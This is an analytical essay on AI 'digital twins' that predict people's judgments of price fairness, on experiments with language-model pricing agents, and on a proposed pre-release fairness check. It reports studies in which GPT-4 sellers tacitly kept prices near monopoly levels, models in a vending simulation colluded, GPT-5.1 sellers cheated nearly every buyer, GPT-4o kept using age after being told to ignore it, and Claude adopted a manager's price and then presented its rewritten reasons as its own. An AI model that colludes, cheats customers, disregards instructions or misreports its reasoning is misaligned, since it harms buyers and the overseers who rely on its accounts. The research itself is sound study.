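The prompts for the simulated British households gave only a few facts about each person, and the model's answers barely correlated with the real people's. Peng and colleagues, whose paper first circulated in 2025 as *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins*, gave a model far more information about each person. They built digital twins from people's answers to about 500 questions, then ran 19 new studies on both the people and their twins. In one study, both groups judged the fees that hotels, landlords and ticket sellers add to their advertised prices.

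*Science Advances* has since published the paper. According to Scimex's *AI 'digital twins' are just 'funhouse mirrors' of the people*, which carries the press release, 1,784 different people took part.

### From 500 answers to a digital twin

The people belong to the Twin-2K-500 panel, which the researchers recruited on Prolific to resemble the US population. Its members had already spent an average of 145 minutes answering questions over four rounds. More than half of the questions (279) came from personality tests, and 85 measured cognitive abilities. The rest covered demographics and economic preferences, or came from classic experiments on biased judgment and a 40-question study of pricing.

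Each twin's prompt, written for OpenAI's GPT-4.1, contained one person's questions and answers (about 128,000 characters), followed by the new survey. The prompt also included an instruction to allow for human cognitive limitations, uncertainty and biases. When a study had several versions, each twin received the same one as its human counterpart.

The team registered its plans before collecting the human answers between April and June 2025. Many of the questions were new, which reduces the risk of memorisation. For comparison, the researchers also ran the model with only 14 demographic facts about each person, and with no personal information.

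### Nineteen fees in seven industries

In the fee study, 400 Americans each judged six fees, drawn at random from a list of 19. They first chose the best definition of each fee from four options and learned the correct answer. Then they rated how fair it was to charge the fee, from 1 ("very unfair") to 7 ("very fair").

People picked the right definition 51.75 per cent of the time, about twice the rate expected from guessing. The twins picked it 99.88 per cent of the time, despite the instruction to allow for human limitations. Participants rated each fee's fairness just after reading its correct definition, but customers at a checkout usually don't see one. If some customers resent a "concession recovery fee" because they don't know what it is, a model that almost always identifies the right definition will probably fail to predict their resentment.

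The average fairness ratings were almost identical, at 3.28 for people and 3.27 for twins. Both are on the unfair side of the midpoint. The agreement is less impressive for single fees, as a selection shows:

| Fee | People | Twins |
|---|---|---|
| Hotel: storing your own items in the mini-fridge | 2.29 | 2.23 |
| Tickets: delivery, physical or electronic | 2.56 | 3.61 |
| Food app: offsetting the impact of regulations | 2.69 | 2.59 |
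| Hotel: resort fee | 3.04 | 2.95 |
| Apartment: non-refundable move-in fee | 3.10 | 3.58 |
| Health care: hospital facility fee | 3.28 | 2.81 |
| Food app: express delivery | 3.64 | 3.00 |
| Food app: service fee | 3.91 | 3.86 |
| Car rental: use of a toll transponder | 4.15 | 3.27 |
| Credit card: foreign transaction | 4.30 | 3.86 |

The twins were too lenient about some fees and too harsh about others, and the errors cancelled out in the overall average. The difference from people was statistically significant for seven of the 19 fees. The average error was 0.32 points, compared with 0.44 for predicting the overall human average of 3.28 for every fee, so the twins did tell the fees apart to some extent. The correlation between the twins' and people's averages for the 19 fees is about 0.64.

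The twins' worst error, which would have been expensive for a ticket seller relying on them, was on the ticket delivery fee. They rated it fifth from the top for fairness, while people rated it third from the bottom, perhaps because the definition includes electronic tickets, which cost almost nothing to send.

Six of the seven significant misses are consistent with the twins giving too little weight to whether the customer had a choice. The twins were too harsh about fees for express delivery, toll transponders and foreign transactions, which customers can usually avoid. They were too lenient about fees for ticket delivery, order processing and moving in, which customers mostly have to pay. The hospital fee is the exception. This pattern was found afterwards in seven fees, so it needs a separate test. A company could easily run one by describing the same fee as optional to some twins and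 compulsory to others.

Dual entitlement only partly explains people's ratings. It fits their dislike of paying a hotel to keep their own food cold, since this costs the hotel very little. It fits less well with their low rating of the regulatory fee, which passes on a cost. Friedman and Toubia's finding that people accept direct costs more readily than indirect ones may help explain that rating, because a customer cannot easily see what regulation adds to the cost of one meal.

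The fairness questions, as worded in the paper, give no dollar amounts. The study therefore shows how people and twins react to types of fees, but not whether twins would judge a $10 resort fee tolerable and a $60 one outrageous.

### The same average with fewer angry customers

For single fees, the standard deviation ranged from 1.50 to 1.94 points for people's ratings and from 0.50 to 0.96 for the twins' ratings. The twins' ratings were therefore under-dispersed, which matters to a seller because complaints come from the people who give the lowest ratings, and an average does not show those ratings.

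Suppose 100 twins and 100 customers rate an invented fee as follows:

| Rating | Twins | Customers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (very unfair) | 0 | 25 |
| 2 | 15 | 15 |
| 3 | 45 | 15 |
| 4 | 35 | 15 |
| 5 | 5 | 15 |
| 6 | 0 | 10 |
| 7 (very fair) | 0 | 5 |

The twins and the customers both give the fee an average rating of exactly 3.3, but the standard deviation is 0.78 for the twins and 1.87 for the customers. Both values are typical of the real study. A quarter of the customers give the fee the lowest possible fairness rating, while 30 customers rate it 5 or higher, compared with only five twins. A seller relying on the twins would expect mild complaints and miss both the strong objections and the support.

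The seller could move the twins' ratings further from their average until their spread resembled that of human ratings. But it would need real customers' answers to know how far to move them, and the adjusted ratings would not show which customers are angry.

The same thing happened in another of the 19 studies, on the fairness of targeted advertising. 357 people read about a company whose new snacks suited its female customers best. The company advertised either to everyone or directly to women, and people rated the plan from 1 ("not at all fair") to 9 ("very fair"). The broad campaign averaged 7.47 and the targeted one 6.38.

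The twins also rated targeting as less fair, by 0.80 points compared with 1.09 for people. (The paper seems to swap the twins' two averages, judging by the surrounding sentence and the statistical tests. They should probably read 7.30 for the broad campaign and 6.50 for the targeted one.) However, 63 per cent of twins gave a rating of exactly 7, compared with 20 per cent of people. Only 1 per cent of twins gave a rating below the midpoint, compared with about 13 per cent of people.

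People's ratings correlated at 0.13 with those of their own twins, so the twins were little help in identifying who objected. The study is about advertising, but a company that charges different customers different prices would face the same difficulty.

### Exaggerated politics

The fee study ended by asking respondents whether the government should regulate pricing practices and whether they would support a ban on separating mandatory fees from base prices. The researchers averaged the two answers on a seven-point scale and compared the average with political ideology, measured on a five-point scale from very liberal to very conservative.

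Support for regulation fell by 0.44 points among people and 0.97 points among twins with each step towards the conservative end of the political scale. Across the whole scale, the difference is about 1.8 points for people and 3.9 for twins. The twins exaggerated the effect of politics, as the political personas in the snow-shovel experiment did, even though the twins were given hundreds of answers from a real person and the personas only a label.

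The twins also favoured regulation more overall, by 0.44 points for a person of average ideology. Together, the two errors make the twins of liberals the least accurate. On the fitted lines, the twin's support is 1.5 points too high for someone two steps more liberal than average and 0.6 points too low for someone two steps more conservative than average.

DAPLab, a Columbia University laboratory that lists the twins among its projects, describes a wider "blue-shift" in which more detailed descriptions of a person make simulated answers more progressive. A company can't assume that adding detail about its customers will make their simulated answers politically neutral.

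The paper does not break the fairness ratings down by ideology. The twins may have exaggerated the effect of politics only when the question was about government, not about the fee itself. If the exaggeration extends to fees, a company that relied on the twins would overestimate the anger of mostly liberal customers.

### What a simulated average is worth

Across all 164 outcomes in the 19 studies, the twins' average differed from people's by 0.352 of a human standard deviation. To put this in perspective, Peng and colleagues compare it with the error from asking only a few people. If people's answers have a standard deviation of σ, the average of n randomly chosen people has an expected squared error of

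σ² / n

The twins' squared error is about (0.352σ)², or 0.124σ². The average of n people's answers has an expected squared error of σ²/n, which equals the twins' when n is about 8. The researchers round this to 10 and conclude that hundreds of twins estimate the average about as accurately as ten people would.

Even this estimate slightly overstates the twins' accuracy, because it squares an average of absolute errors and so understates the effect of the largest misses. The average of n people has a mean absolute error of about 0.8σ/√n, which equals 0.352σ when n is only about five.

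The twins did better on fees, with an average error of about 0.19 standard deviations for a single fee. By the second method, that is equivalent to asking about 18 people. A company comparing 500 possible fees might find the twins useful for a first sort, since asking 18 people about each fee would take 9,000 answers.

Adding more twins would not help much. It would reduce sampling error, but not the errors that come from the model they share, so a million twins could misjudge the ticket delivery fee as badly as the 131 that rated it. Twins given all 500 answers also estimated population averages no better than personas built from demographics alone.

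The personal information is more useful for ranking people, although the results are still modest. The twins achieved an average correlation of about 0.20 without using anyone's answers to the question being predicted. A standard machine-learning program with the same personal information needed about 180 people's answers to that question to match them. Even with 650 people's answers, the program's correlation stayed below 0.29, which suggests that the 500 questions contain limited information about how someone will answer a new one.

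The researchers also tested GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, DeepSeek and a version of GPT-4.1 that they had trained further on the panel's answers, but ordinary GPT-4.1 at temperature zero gave the best results overall, with a correlation of 0.232. Models released since then may do better, but they can't recover information that the 500 answers don't contain.

### Five ways the twins distort people

Peng and colleagues compare the twins to funhouse mirrors and name five distortions. Two of them, insufficient individuation and stereotyping, concern how little the personal information changed the answers. Answers varied less among twins than among people in 154 of the 164 outcomes. Twins also tended to answer more like a generic person with their human's demographics than like the human. On a scale from 0 to 1, a twin's answer differed on average by 0.252 from its human's answer, by 0.175 from that of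 a model with no personal information, and by 0.132 from that of a persona built from the human's demographics.

Part of the distance between twins and people arises because people don't always give the same answer twice. When panel members answered earlier questions a second time, their two sets of answers matched with an accuracy of 0.817 (a distance of 0.183), compared with 0.748 for the twins in the new studies. The questions were different, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that even a perfect twin would have a distance noticeably above zero.

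The twins showed representation bias, meaning that they were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes, moderate politics and moderate religious attendance. They predicted the reactions of customers with little money less well, and a fee usually matters most to these customers.

The researchers also report ideological biases. The twins' answers were more optimistic than people's about human nature and technology. The twins judged online ad targeting less invasive of privacy and were less averse to hiring algorithms. If they are also less averse to pricing algorithms, they would underestimate objections like those the Dutch respondents had to a hotel site that charges Apple users more.

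The fifth distortion is hyper-rationality. One example is the near-perfect score on fee definitions, and another comes from a study of luxury sweaters that cost $532 on average. People who saw pictures of the sweaters typically guessed that one cost about $150, while twins that received written descriptions guessed about $340. The twins were more accurate, but people judge a price against what they believe is normal, so a model with a higher estimate of the normal price may rate an expensive sweater as fairer than customers do.

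The twins could also be irrational when the experiment was famous. In one such study, people were more likely to be organ donors if they had to opt out than if they had to opt in. When 600 panel members answered the original questions, the default made no clear difference, and 61 per cent of those who could opt out remained donors. Among their twins, 88 per cent did, and the default effect was strong. In a version about green electricity with altered company names, people showed a default effect but the twins showed no clear effect.

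This is probably because GPT-4.1 had learned the published organ donation result from its training text. A twin asked about the snow shovel might similarly reproduce the 1986 verdict even if the person it represents did not object to the higher price.

### Punishing slight and severe unfairness alike

The twins judged fees too mildly at the extremes of the scale, but simulated people in the punishment game of *Outraged AI* were much harsher than real ones. Two players had earned 30 points together, and one proposed how to divide them. An observer with 10 points could accept the division or give up a set number of points, from 0 to 9, to reduce the proposer's earnings to zero. Each observer saw 60 cases, which combined six divisions, from 15–15 to 20–10, with the ten amounts the observer could be asked to give up.

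The researchers compared 1,017 Chinese-speaking adults with four models: GPT-3.5, o3-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1. Each model answered once for every participant, using a persona with that person's age, gender and scores on five psychological questionnaires. People punished more as the inequality grew, but the models punished taking one extra point nearly as much as taking five.

All four models also punished more often than people did, and the cost of punishing generally deterred them less. GPT-3.5 even punished more often when punishing cost more. The two models trained to reason before answering, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, were closer to people than the other two but still harsher.

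Asking people and models to report their feelings before deciding made both more likely to punish, and the increase was larger for three of the four models than for people. A company that asks simulated customers how a price makes them feel before asking whether they would stop buying may get more refusals than it would from real customers.

The game is only loosely related to prices. The observer is not a buyer and loses nothing from the unequal division. An equal split is the obvious standard of fairness in the game, but prices have no such standard, so people judge them by the usual price, the seller's costs and the reason for an increase. The most unequal division still gave the second player a third of the points, so the game never tested extreme unfairness. The observer's 10 points were also a weak incentive, worth only a tenth of a yuan to a person and nothing to a model.

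The answer format may explain why the models' responses were harsh in the game and mild about fees. The observer could only accept the division or take everything from the proposer, so a model with a slight but consistent tendency to punish would punish nearly every time. On a seven-point scale, the same tendency produces answers clustered just below the middle. Asking simulated customers whether they would leave could therefore overstate their reaction to a small fee, and asking them to rate its fairness could understate their reaction to a hated one. To separate the two effects, researchers would have to ask people and twins about the same fee at several dollar amounts, using both kinds of question.

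## Language models that set prices themselves

The digital twins rated fees that someone else had set. A pricing agent is an AI system that sets or changes prices itself, with little or no human approval of each change and usually with an instruction to make money. GPT-4's left-leaning personas always called the $20 snow shovel unfair, but GPT-4 might still raise the price above $15 if a hardware store let it set the price.

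A model can predict a fairness judgment if its answer matches people's when a researcher asks what is fair. To act on that judgment when setting a price, the model must also allow for customers' reactions when nobody has mentioned them, and keep the price down even though a higher one would earn more.

### Two GPT-4 sellers

In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had two copies of GPT-4 compete as sellers of similar products. In each of a run's 300 periods, both models set a price, and a formula determined how many units each sold. The prompt gave each model its cost per unit, both sellers' prices for up to 100 past periods, its own sales and profits, and the notes it had written the period before. The prompt made maximising long-run profit each model's top priority and did not mention collusion. The sellers could communicate only through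 their prices.

With prices scaled so that a unit costs 1, the formula is:

units sold = 100 × A ÷ (A + B + 1)

Here A is e raised to the power (2 − own price) ÷ 0.25, and B is the same expression with the rival's price. The competitive price is 1.47, at which neither seller can gain by changing its price alone and each earns about 22. A single company that owned both products would charge 1.92 and earn about 34 on each. Two separate sellers would also earn more at 1.92, but by the formula either could then cut its price to 1.66 and earn 41, while the other's profit fell to 20. This incentive to undercut normally keeps competitors' prices down.

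GPT-4's prices were above the competitive level on average with both prompts that the researchers tested. They ran each prompt 21 times and averaged the prices over the last 50 periods. With a prompt containing a warning against undermining profitability, the sellers' combined profit was close to the monopoly level, and some prices exceeded the monopoly price of 1.92. With a prompt stating that undercutting the competitor usually increases sales, the average price was 1.69, about halfway between the competitive and monopoly prices.

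In February 2026, Fish and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2 and the profitability prompt. The average price was 1.79, about 70 per cent of the way to the monopoly price, though the median was 1.72. In follow-up work, they found the same tendency, to varying degrees, in Claude and Gemini models.

Costs never changed in these runs, so any increase above a price that buyers had become used to would be unfair under dual entitlement. But the simulated buyers responded only to current prices, so a seller that raised its price overnight lost no more sales than if it had always charged that much. Predicting resentment would not have helped a seller make more profit. The experiment cannot show how the models would set prices if angry customers left for good.

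### Small changes in the instructions

The two prompts differed only in the last few lines of their opening paragraph. When asked, models given the profitability prompt consistently answered that pricing below a competitor typically sells more. They still charged more than models whose prompt included that information. The other prompt also encouraged "risky or aggressive" experiments, so the reminder about sales may not explain the whole difference. Still, a model's ability to predict that customers resent a price increase after a snowstorm might also have little effect on the prices it sets unless the prompt includes a reminder.

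A third prompt added to the lower-price prompt a statement that profit received sooner is always better than profit received later. In economic theory, this should make a seller less worried about a rival's future retaliation and more willing to undercut that rival. The average price was about the same, at 1.685 compared with 1.689 without the addition, and the models' plans were 1.7 times as likely to discuss price wars. The researchers speculate that mentioning the future at all, even to play it down, led the models to consider it more.

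The models' written plans slightly influenced their prices. Fish and colleagues reset the original runs to an early period, replaced one seller's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war, and let it set the price again. Over 3,024 such trials, the price rose by an average of 0.039. Sentences about undercutting the competitor lowered it by 0.038. Both changes are less than a tenth of the difference between the competitive and monopoly prices. The same method could test whether a note that customers would find an increase unfair holds the price down, but the researchers did not try this.

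### An instruction to be fair

In *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, Erlei and Meub (2026) put fairness directly into the instructions. Their market resembles car repair, where only the seller knows what the customer needs. GPT-5.1 played four sellers and four buyers. Each buyer was equally likely to have a small or a big problem. A cheap treatment cost the seller 2 and solved only small problems, while an expensive one cost 6 and solved both. A buyer paid for treatment whether or not it worked, gained 10 if it did, and received 1.6 for staying out of the market.

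Sellers posted a price for each treatment. They could then cheat, for instance by giving the cheap treatment to someone with a big problem or by charging the high price for cheap work. The researchers varied the seller's objective and the rules of the market, and ran 50 one-off markets for each combination. The average posted prices, for the cheap and the expensive treatment, were:

| Seller's objective | No rules | Must charge for the treatment given | Must solve the problem |
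|---|---|---|---|
| Own payoff | 5 and 7 | 5 and 9 | 8 and 8 |
| None stated | 5 and 8 | 4 and 7 | 8 and 8 |
| Fairness between seller and buyer | 4 and 8 | 6 and 8 | 6 and 8 |
| Total payoff of seller and buyer | 2 and 6 | 2 and 3 | 2 and 6 |

Without rules, the fairness objective barely changed the posted prices, but it greatly changed what buyers would get for their money. Sellers with no stated objective, and those pursuing their own payoff, always planned to give the cheap treatment and charge the high price. The fairness objective removed most of this cheating.

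When sellers had to charge for the treatment they actually gave, the fairness objective raised prices from 4 and 7 to 6 and 8. The higher prices divide the gains equally if the seller is honest. With a small problem, the buyer gains 10 − 6 = 4 and the seller gains 6 − 2 = 4, and with a big problem each gains 2. An equal split is a sensible standard in a one-off game that has no usual price, but shoppers compare a price with the terms they are used to. If a store simply told its agent to be fair, the agent could raise a familiar price to even out the gains, which most people in the 1986 surveys would probably have called unfair.

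The simulated buyers did not reward honesty either. None bought from the fair sellers who charged 6 and 8, though doing so would have left them with 3 on average. They all bought from the sellers with no stated objective who charged 4 and 7. If those sellers gave everyone the cheap treatment, a buyer would be left with only 1, less than they would get by staying at home.

Erlei and Meub also ran 16-round markets and compared them with a 2011 experiment by Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, in which people played almost the same game. When there were no rules and buyers could not recognise sellers from earlier rounds, human sellers gave 73 per cent of buyers with big problems the cheap treatment. GPT-5.1 did so 99.8 per cent of the time with no stated objective and 1.7 per cent with the fairness objective. A few words in the prompt switched the model from one nearly uniform behaviour to another,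 as with GPT-4's answers about shovels, while people were in between.

The fair sellers also earned less than the human sellers, roughly breaking even in those markets while the humans earned 2.36 per round. The prompt had made fairness their only concern ("You only care about fairness between yourself and Player B"). A company would more likely ask for profit within limits that customers accept, which the experiment did not test.

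### Hourly rates for freelancers

In *When AI Sets Wages*, Cohen, Hage-Youssef and Khern-am-nuai asked eight models to recommend an hourly rate for each of 60,000 real profiles from an online freelancing platform, whereas the sellers in the previous two experiments traded in invented markets. The profiles covered six fields, including bookkeeping and graphic design, and their average rate was $23.60. Every model's average was higher, ranging from $30.72 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet (30 per cent more) to $45.77 for Gemini 2.5 Flash (94 per cent more).

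*When AI is used to set wages, it sets them higher* (2025), an announcement from the researchers' university, McGill, calls the $23.60 the wage that humans "recommended". Freelancers were actually advertising that rate in competition with one another, so it is not a judgment of what would be fair. The prompt asked for the "right" rate, which could mean the fair rate, the usual one or the most profitable one. The result therefore doesn't contradict Soatto's finding that GPT-3 named a lower fair wage than people did.

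To look for discrimination, the researchers changed one detail of a profile and left the rest alone. They report the gaps in detail for GPT-4o and say the other models behaved similarly. Moving American freelancers to the Philippines on paper cut their average recommended rate from $71.12 to $32.81. Moving Filipino freelancers to the United States raised theirs from $19.07 to $39.40. GPT-4o also recommended more for a 60-year-old than for a 22-year-old. The researchers then added instructions to ignore the detail, at first politely and then emphatically:

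| Gap in GPT-4o's recommended rate | Ordinary prompt | Instruction to ignore it | Emphatic instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States over Philippines, Filipino profiles | 106.6% | 54.1% | 24.7% |
| Age 60 over age 22 | 46.0% | 46.9% | 42.6% |

The emphatic wording removed about three quarters of the location gap but almost none of the age gap. Cohen and colleagues suspect that the effect of age is deeply embedded in the models' training. They may also have contributed to it by deleting every sign of work experience from the profiles, which left age as the only clue to experience. That could explain why GPT-4o used age at all, but not why it continued after a direct instruction to stop. A model could likewise disregard a rule against raising prices in an emergency.

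Changing the freelancer's first name from a man's to a woman's made no significant difference to the price, even when the prompt included an instruction to take gender into account. A gap appeared only when the prompt included a claim that one sex was charging much more and an instruction to do the same. The gap was 22.2 per cent in favour of women or 19.8 per cent in favour of men, depending on the claim. Born and colleagues found more gender bias when they asked models what salary a candidate should aim for, perhaps because a full freelancer profile gives a model more information than a name does.

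Prices set by models can also be less discriminatory than prices set by people. *Generative AI and Price Discrimination in the Housing Market* compared AI-generated and human prices for American homes, and the racial gap tended to be smaller in the AI-generated prices.

GPT-4o had to explain each rate, and one pair of explanations shows that it can mention fairness without this limiting the price it sets. It recommended $35 an hour for a photo editor in the United States and $25 for the same profile in the Philippines, and added that $25 "still delivers fair compensation". The researchers chose this example, so it does not show how often such explanations occur.

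### Prices that a manager suggests

The price a model recommends may also depend on what the person using it wants to hear. Cohen and Hage-Youssef tested this with Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini in *Confirmation Bias in LLM Pricing Recommendations*. They also tested Gemini 3 Flash but left it out because its results were unstable. The manuscript is on the website of the consultancy CRA, and CRA's *What happens when AI sets wages* (2025) lists Cohen as a senior consultant at the firm. A firm that sells advice could benefit from doubts about AI advice, but the data, prompts and code are public, so others can check the results.

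Claude and GPT-5.4 Mini recommended a price for a product that cost $12 to make. The researchers also gave them a price suggested by an intern, a manager or a reputable consulting firm, either in the prompt or after the model had answered. Both models moved towards the suggested price, but they moved less when it was less plausible. Claude often adopted the suggested price after a single follow-up message, then rewrote its reasons as if it had reached that price independently. GPT-5.4 Mini changed its answers more cautiously.

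Claude's resistance to extreme suggestions protected the seller more than the buyer. In conversations where it had not yet given way, Claude still rejected a price of $10, which is below cost, 87 per cent of the time after repeated follow-ups, but rejected $160, more than 13 times the cost, only 19 per cent of the time. Its resistance to less extreme suggestions hardly differed between high and low prices. A manager who wants a steep price increase could probably get Claude to recommend it and justify it convincingly, so a model's stated reasons are poor evidence that it gave any weight to fairness.

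### From judging a price to setting one

Fish and colleagues had a single exchange with ChatGPT in October 2024 that comes closest to comparing how a model judges pricing with how it acts. They asked whether its help in setting prices would lead them to collude with other sellers. ChatGPT replied that it would not, called price fixing illegal and unethical in many jurisdictions, and offered to help set "fair and competitive prices independently". In their earlier experiment, GPT-4 had kept prices well above the competitive level.

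ChatGPT rejected an agreement with competitors, and the simulated sellers never made one, so its answer does not directly contradict their pricing. The exchange also took place months after the main experiment, possibly with a different version of GPT-4. Still, a shopkeeper who relied on the answer would have expected lower prices than GPT-4 set.

Models may behave worse when they can talk to each other. Fish and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment by the company Andon Labs on Vending-Bench, a simulation in which models run vending-machine businesses. The models could communicate, and they used this to collude. Outside simulations, several big airlines, including Delta and Virgin Atlantic, have begun to use generative AI for pricing, according to a 2025 Bloomberg Businessweek article that Fish and colleagues also cite.

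None of these experiments had the same model both judge the fairness of price increases and set prices, so they leave the link between the two untested. Researchers could test it directly by asking a model whether raising the snow shovels' price to $20 is fair and, in a fresh prompt, putting the same model in charge of the store on the morning after the storm. The customers would remember the previous day's price and might not come back.

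## Testing an AI pricing agent against predicted fairness judgments before release

As a pre-deployment check, a company could have its pricing agent run an imaginary store before letting it set real prices. A second model could predict how people would judge each price the agent chose, so the company could find the ones likely to seem unfair.

### How the check would work

The company first runs the agent through a few months of simulated trading. It gives the agent the store's costs, stock, past sales and competitors' prices, and records every price change the agent makes. The simulation should include rare events, such as a storm, a supplier's price increase or the closure of the only rival. Replaying a real winter would be better than inventing one, because models sometimes recognise a textbook scenario as a test, as they did with the money illusion questions.

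A program then turns each planned change into a vignette by filling in a fixed template with the old price, how long customers have paid it, the new price, any change in the store's costs, who will pay, and what has just happened. For the shovels, the vignette would be close to the 1986 question, with the added detail that the store's costs have not changed.

A separate model, the checker, reads each vignette in a fresh prompt and predicts what share of a named population, such as adults in Ohio in 2026, would judge the pricing unfair. The prompt asks what percentage of these people would choose each of the four answers. In a comparison by Hu and colleagues, this method worked best for instruction-tuned models.

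If the language model predicts that more than a set share of people, say 50 per cent, would judge a price change unfair, the change goes to a person who can approve, amend or reject it. If many of the flagged changes have the same cause, the company can rewrite the agent's instructions and run the simulation again. The check covers only the situations in the simulation, so a cautious company would keep running the check after release.

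### Related proposals and their results

Nobody seems to have published a trial of the whole procedure on prices, though companies may run similar checks without publishing them. Researchers have proposed or tested parts of the procedure in other fields.

The screening step has a precedent in text-based games. In *What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?* (2021), a language model trained on everyday moral judgments scored a game-playing agent's actions for immorality, and those scoring above a fixed threshold counted as immoral. *Can Artificial Intelligence Embody Moral Values?* (2024) describes the same arrangement as an "artificial conscience" and gives the example of returning a book to its shelf, which passes. *A Greek Government Decisions Dataset for Public-Sector Analysis and Insight* (2025) proposes a more elaborate screen, in which several models with different roles would debate each new government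 decision and look for conflicts with existing law. The hard part of a price check is predicting what share of a particular public would object, which none of these screens has to do.

The closest proposal for using predicted judgments in this way comes from law, where courts often ask what a reasonable person would think. Arbel (2025), in *The Generative Reasonable Person*, suggests that judges and regulators use language models as a cheap estimate of ordinary people's judgments, though not as the final authority. He used nearly 10,000 simulated decisions to repeat three published experiments on negligence, consent and contracts. Like people, the models rated hidden fees as more enforceable than fair. A checker needs to assess fairness separately from enforceability, since a legal fee can still drive customers away. But the models were better at identifying which factors matter to people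 than at estimating how much each one matters, and a check with a numerical threshold depends on those estimates.

*Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco, 2026) reports a larger comparison. The researchers asked 26 models what amount would be reasonable for each of 25 things, including the interest rate on a loan, the price of a permit to demonstrate in a park and a restaurant's surcharge to pay its kitchen staff a living wage. About half of the 500 human participants answered the same questions, and the rest gave an ideal amount. The models' answers differed detectably from people's but often fell within the range that people gave. They were also more uniform and tended to favour governments and corporations. A pricing checker that favoured corporations would let through too many of the seller's price increases.

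### Why use a model at all

A company can run a survey for much less than $65,000, the estimate Arbel cites for each survey the US federal government runs. Patel and colleagues paid participants an average of $12.57 an hour to answer 25 questions, which took under seven minutes, so each answer cost about 6 cents. At that rate, 100 people's judgments of each of 200 price changes would cost about $1,100, plus the recruitment website's fees and extra pay because vignettes take longer to read. Cost is therefore a weak reason to use a model for 200 changes, but a much better one for an agent that makes 10,000 changes a week, because the same number of judgments per change would cost about $56,000 every week.

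A language model can predict fairness judgments quickly enough to test a price that goes up the morning after a storm. It can also predict them for combinations of events that no company would think worth a survey, such as a power cut in a town where the store has no competitor.

Checking that an agent complies with the law can't replace this test, because the law leaves out many fairness norms. Elias and colleagues note that most American states have laws against price gouging, but these typically cover only essential goods during a declared emergency, so they may not apply in an ordinary snowstorm. Even where the laws apply, they can differ from the public's judgments of fairness. Buccafusco and colleagues point out that California's law can penalise a store for ending a generous discount during an emergency, while a store that always charged more may keep its prices. Answers to the car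 dealer question suggest that the public is more forgiving of withdrawn discounts.

### What 200 planned price changes would look like

The following numbers are invented. Suppose that the agent plans 200 price changes, and that most customers would call 20 of them unfair. The checker catches 85 per cent of those 20 and wrongly flags 10 per cent of the other 180:

| | Most customers would call it unfair | Most customers would accept it | Total |
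|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 17 | 18 | 35 |
| Not flagged | 3 | 162 | 165 |
| Total | 20 | 180 | 200 |

The reviewer has 35 changes to review, and slightly more than half are false alarms. Reviewing them is still a good use of time, because 35 changes picked at random would include only three or four unfair ones. The check reduces the number of unfair changes that reach customers unexamined from 20 to 3.

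The proportion of flags that are false alarms depends heavily on how often the agent makes unfair changes. If only 4 of the 200 changes were unfair, a checker with the same error rates would flag about 23, and about 20 of those flags would be false. A reviewer who finds that most flags are wrong may start approving the flagged changes without much thought, so the check could become less effective as the agent improves.

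Errors are most likely near the threshold, in cases that divide people about evenly, such as the factory that kept its savings. These errors matter much less than large ones, such as the digital twins' error on the ticket delivery fee.

Nobody has measured these error rates for prices, and a company would find the checker's misses especially hard to count. If it surveyed customers about 20 of the 165 unflagged changes, chosen at random, the sample would have about a two-in-three chance of including none of the 3 unfair ones, and the company would then find no misses. Even if it surveyed people about all 200 changes and found that the checker had caught 17 of the 20 unfair ones, the checker's long-run catch rate could be anywhere from about 64 to 95 per cent.

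### Old norms, other people's norms and angry minorities

A checker may apply an outdated norm. One that had learned the 1986 result would flag the $20 shovel, although fewer than half of respondents objected when Buccafusco and colleagues asked again in 2020. The amounts it treats as normal may also be out of date, which is one possible explanation for the $5.32 gap Soatto reported between the fair wages given by GPT-3 and those given by people.

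Stating current prices and wages in the vignette fixes outdated amounts. Outdated norms are harder to fix, and the company needs fresh human answers to find them, though a small selection of vignettes each year might be enough. If people have become more tolerant since the model's training, the company gets extra false alarms, which a reviewer can dismiss. But if they have turned against a practice, the checker passes it and no reviewer sees it, so the yearly selection should include plenty of price changes that the checker passed.

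The predicted norm may also be that of people unlike the grocer's customers. Patel and colleagues found signs that the models' answers were closest to those of white, male, older and more educated respondents, so a discount grocer with mostly young or low-paid customers could get predictions that are accurate for other people but not for them. Naming the population in the prompt is a start, but descriptions of people can produce caricatures, as the political personas did. *We Need Strong Preconditions For Using Simulations In Policy* (2026) argues that nobody should simulate a population without its participation, or treat simulations of marginalised groups as neutral technical results. The paper is about government policy, but a grocer could follow the same principle by recruiting its human panel from its own customers and reporting the checker's errors separately for each main group.

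A third problem is that a majority threshold ignores strong feelings among a minority. In the 2020 survey, 43 per cent of people called the $4 hand sanitizer unfair, but only 8 per cent called it very unfair. If 43 per cent also called another price unfair, but 35 per cent called it very unfair, that price could cause far more trouble. Both prices would still pass a threshold of 50 per cent.

A second threshold would help, for instance one that flags any change that more than 15 per cent of customers would call very unfair. But simulated answers vary less than human ones, so a checker could predict 5 per cent where the true figure is 25. The company would have to compare predictions with real answers to set the threshold, which might end up at 4 or 5 per cent. Running the check separately for groups that a price affects differently would also help. If 20 per cent of all customers resent a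 fee, they could include nearly every customer without a car.

### Missing details and convenient reasons

People can object to a price because of something the vignette leaves out. In December 2014, a gunman took hostages in a Sydney café and the police locked down the surrounding area. According to Elias and colleagues, Uber's fares rose fourfold as the news spread. After public condemnation, the company apologised and offered refunds and free rides. A program that wrote vignettes from Uber's data might have described only a sudden rise in demand, which a checker could have mistaken for the usual demand on a busy Friday night.

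Buyers also have more than one reference price. *A Methodological Framework and Questionnaire for Investigating Perceived Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) cites research finding that people compare a price with what they paid before, what other buyers pay and what competitors charge, and that better service can make a higher price seem fair. The template should have a space for each of these factors and for local news. If a fact is uncertain, the company can run the vignette both ways and flag the change if either version crosses the threshold.

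The drawback of a fuller vignette is that it describes things customers may never find out. In the Dutch surveys by Poort and Zuiderveen Borgesius, most people worried that price adjustments might go unnoticed. A vignette about a personal price measures how people would react if they learned about it. That seems the right test, since a pricing policy that customers accept only while they don't know about it could fail once a newspaper reports it.

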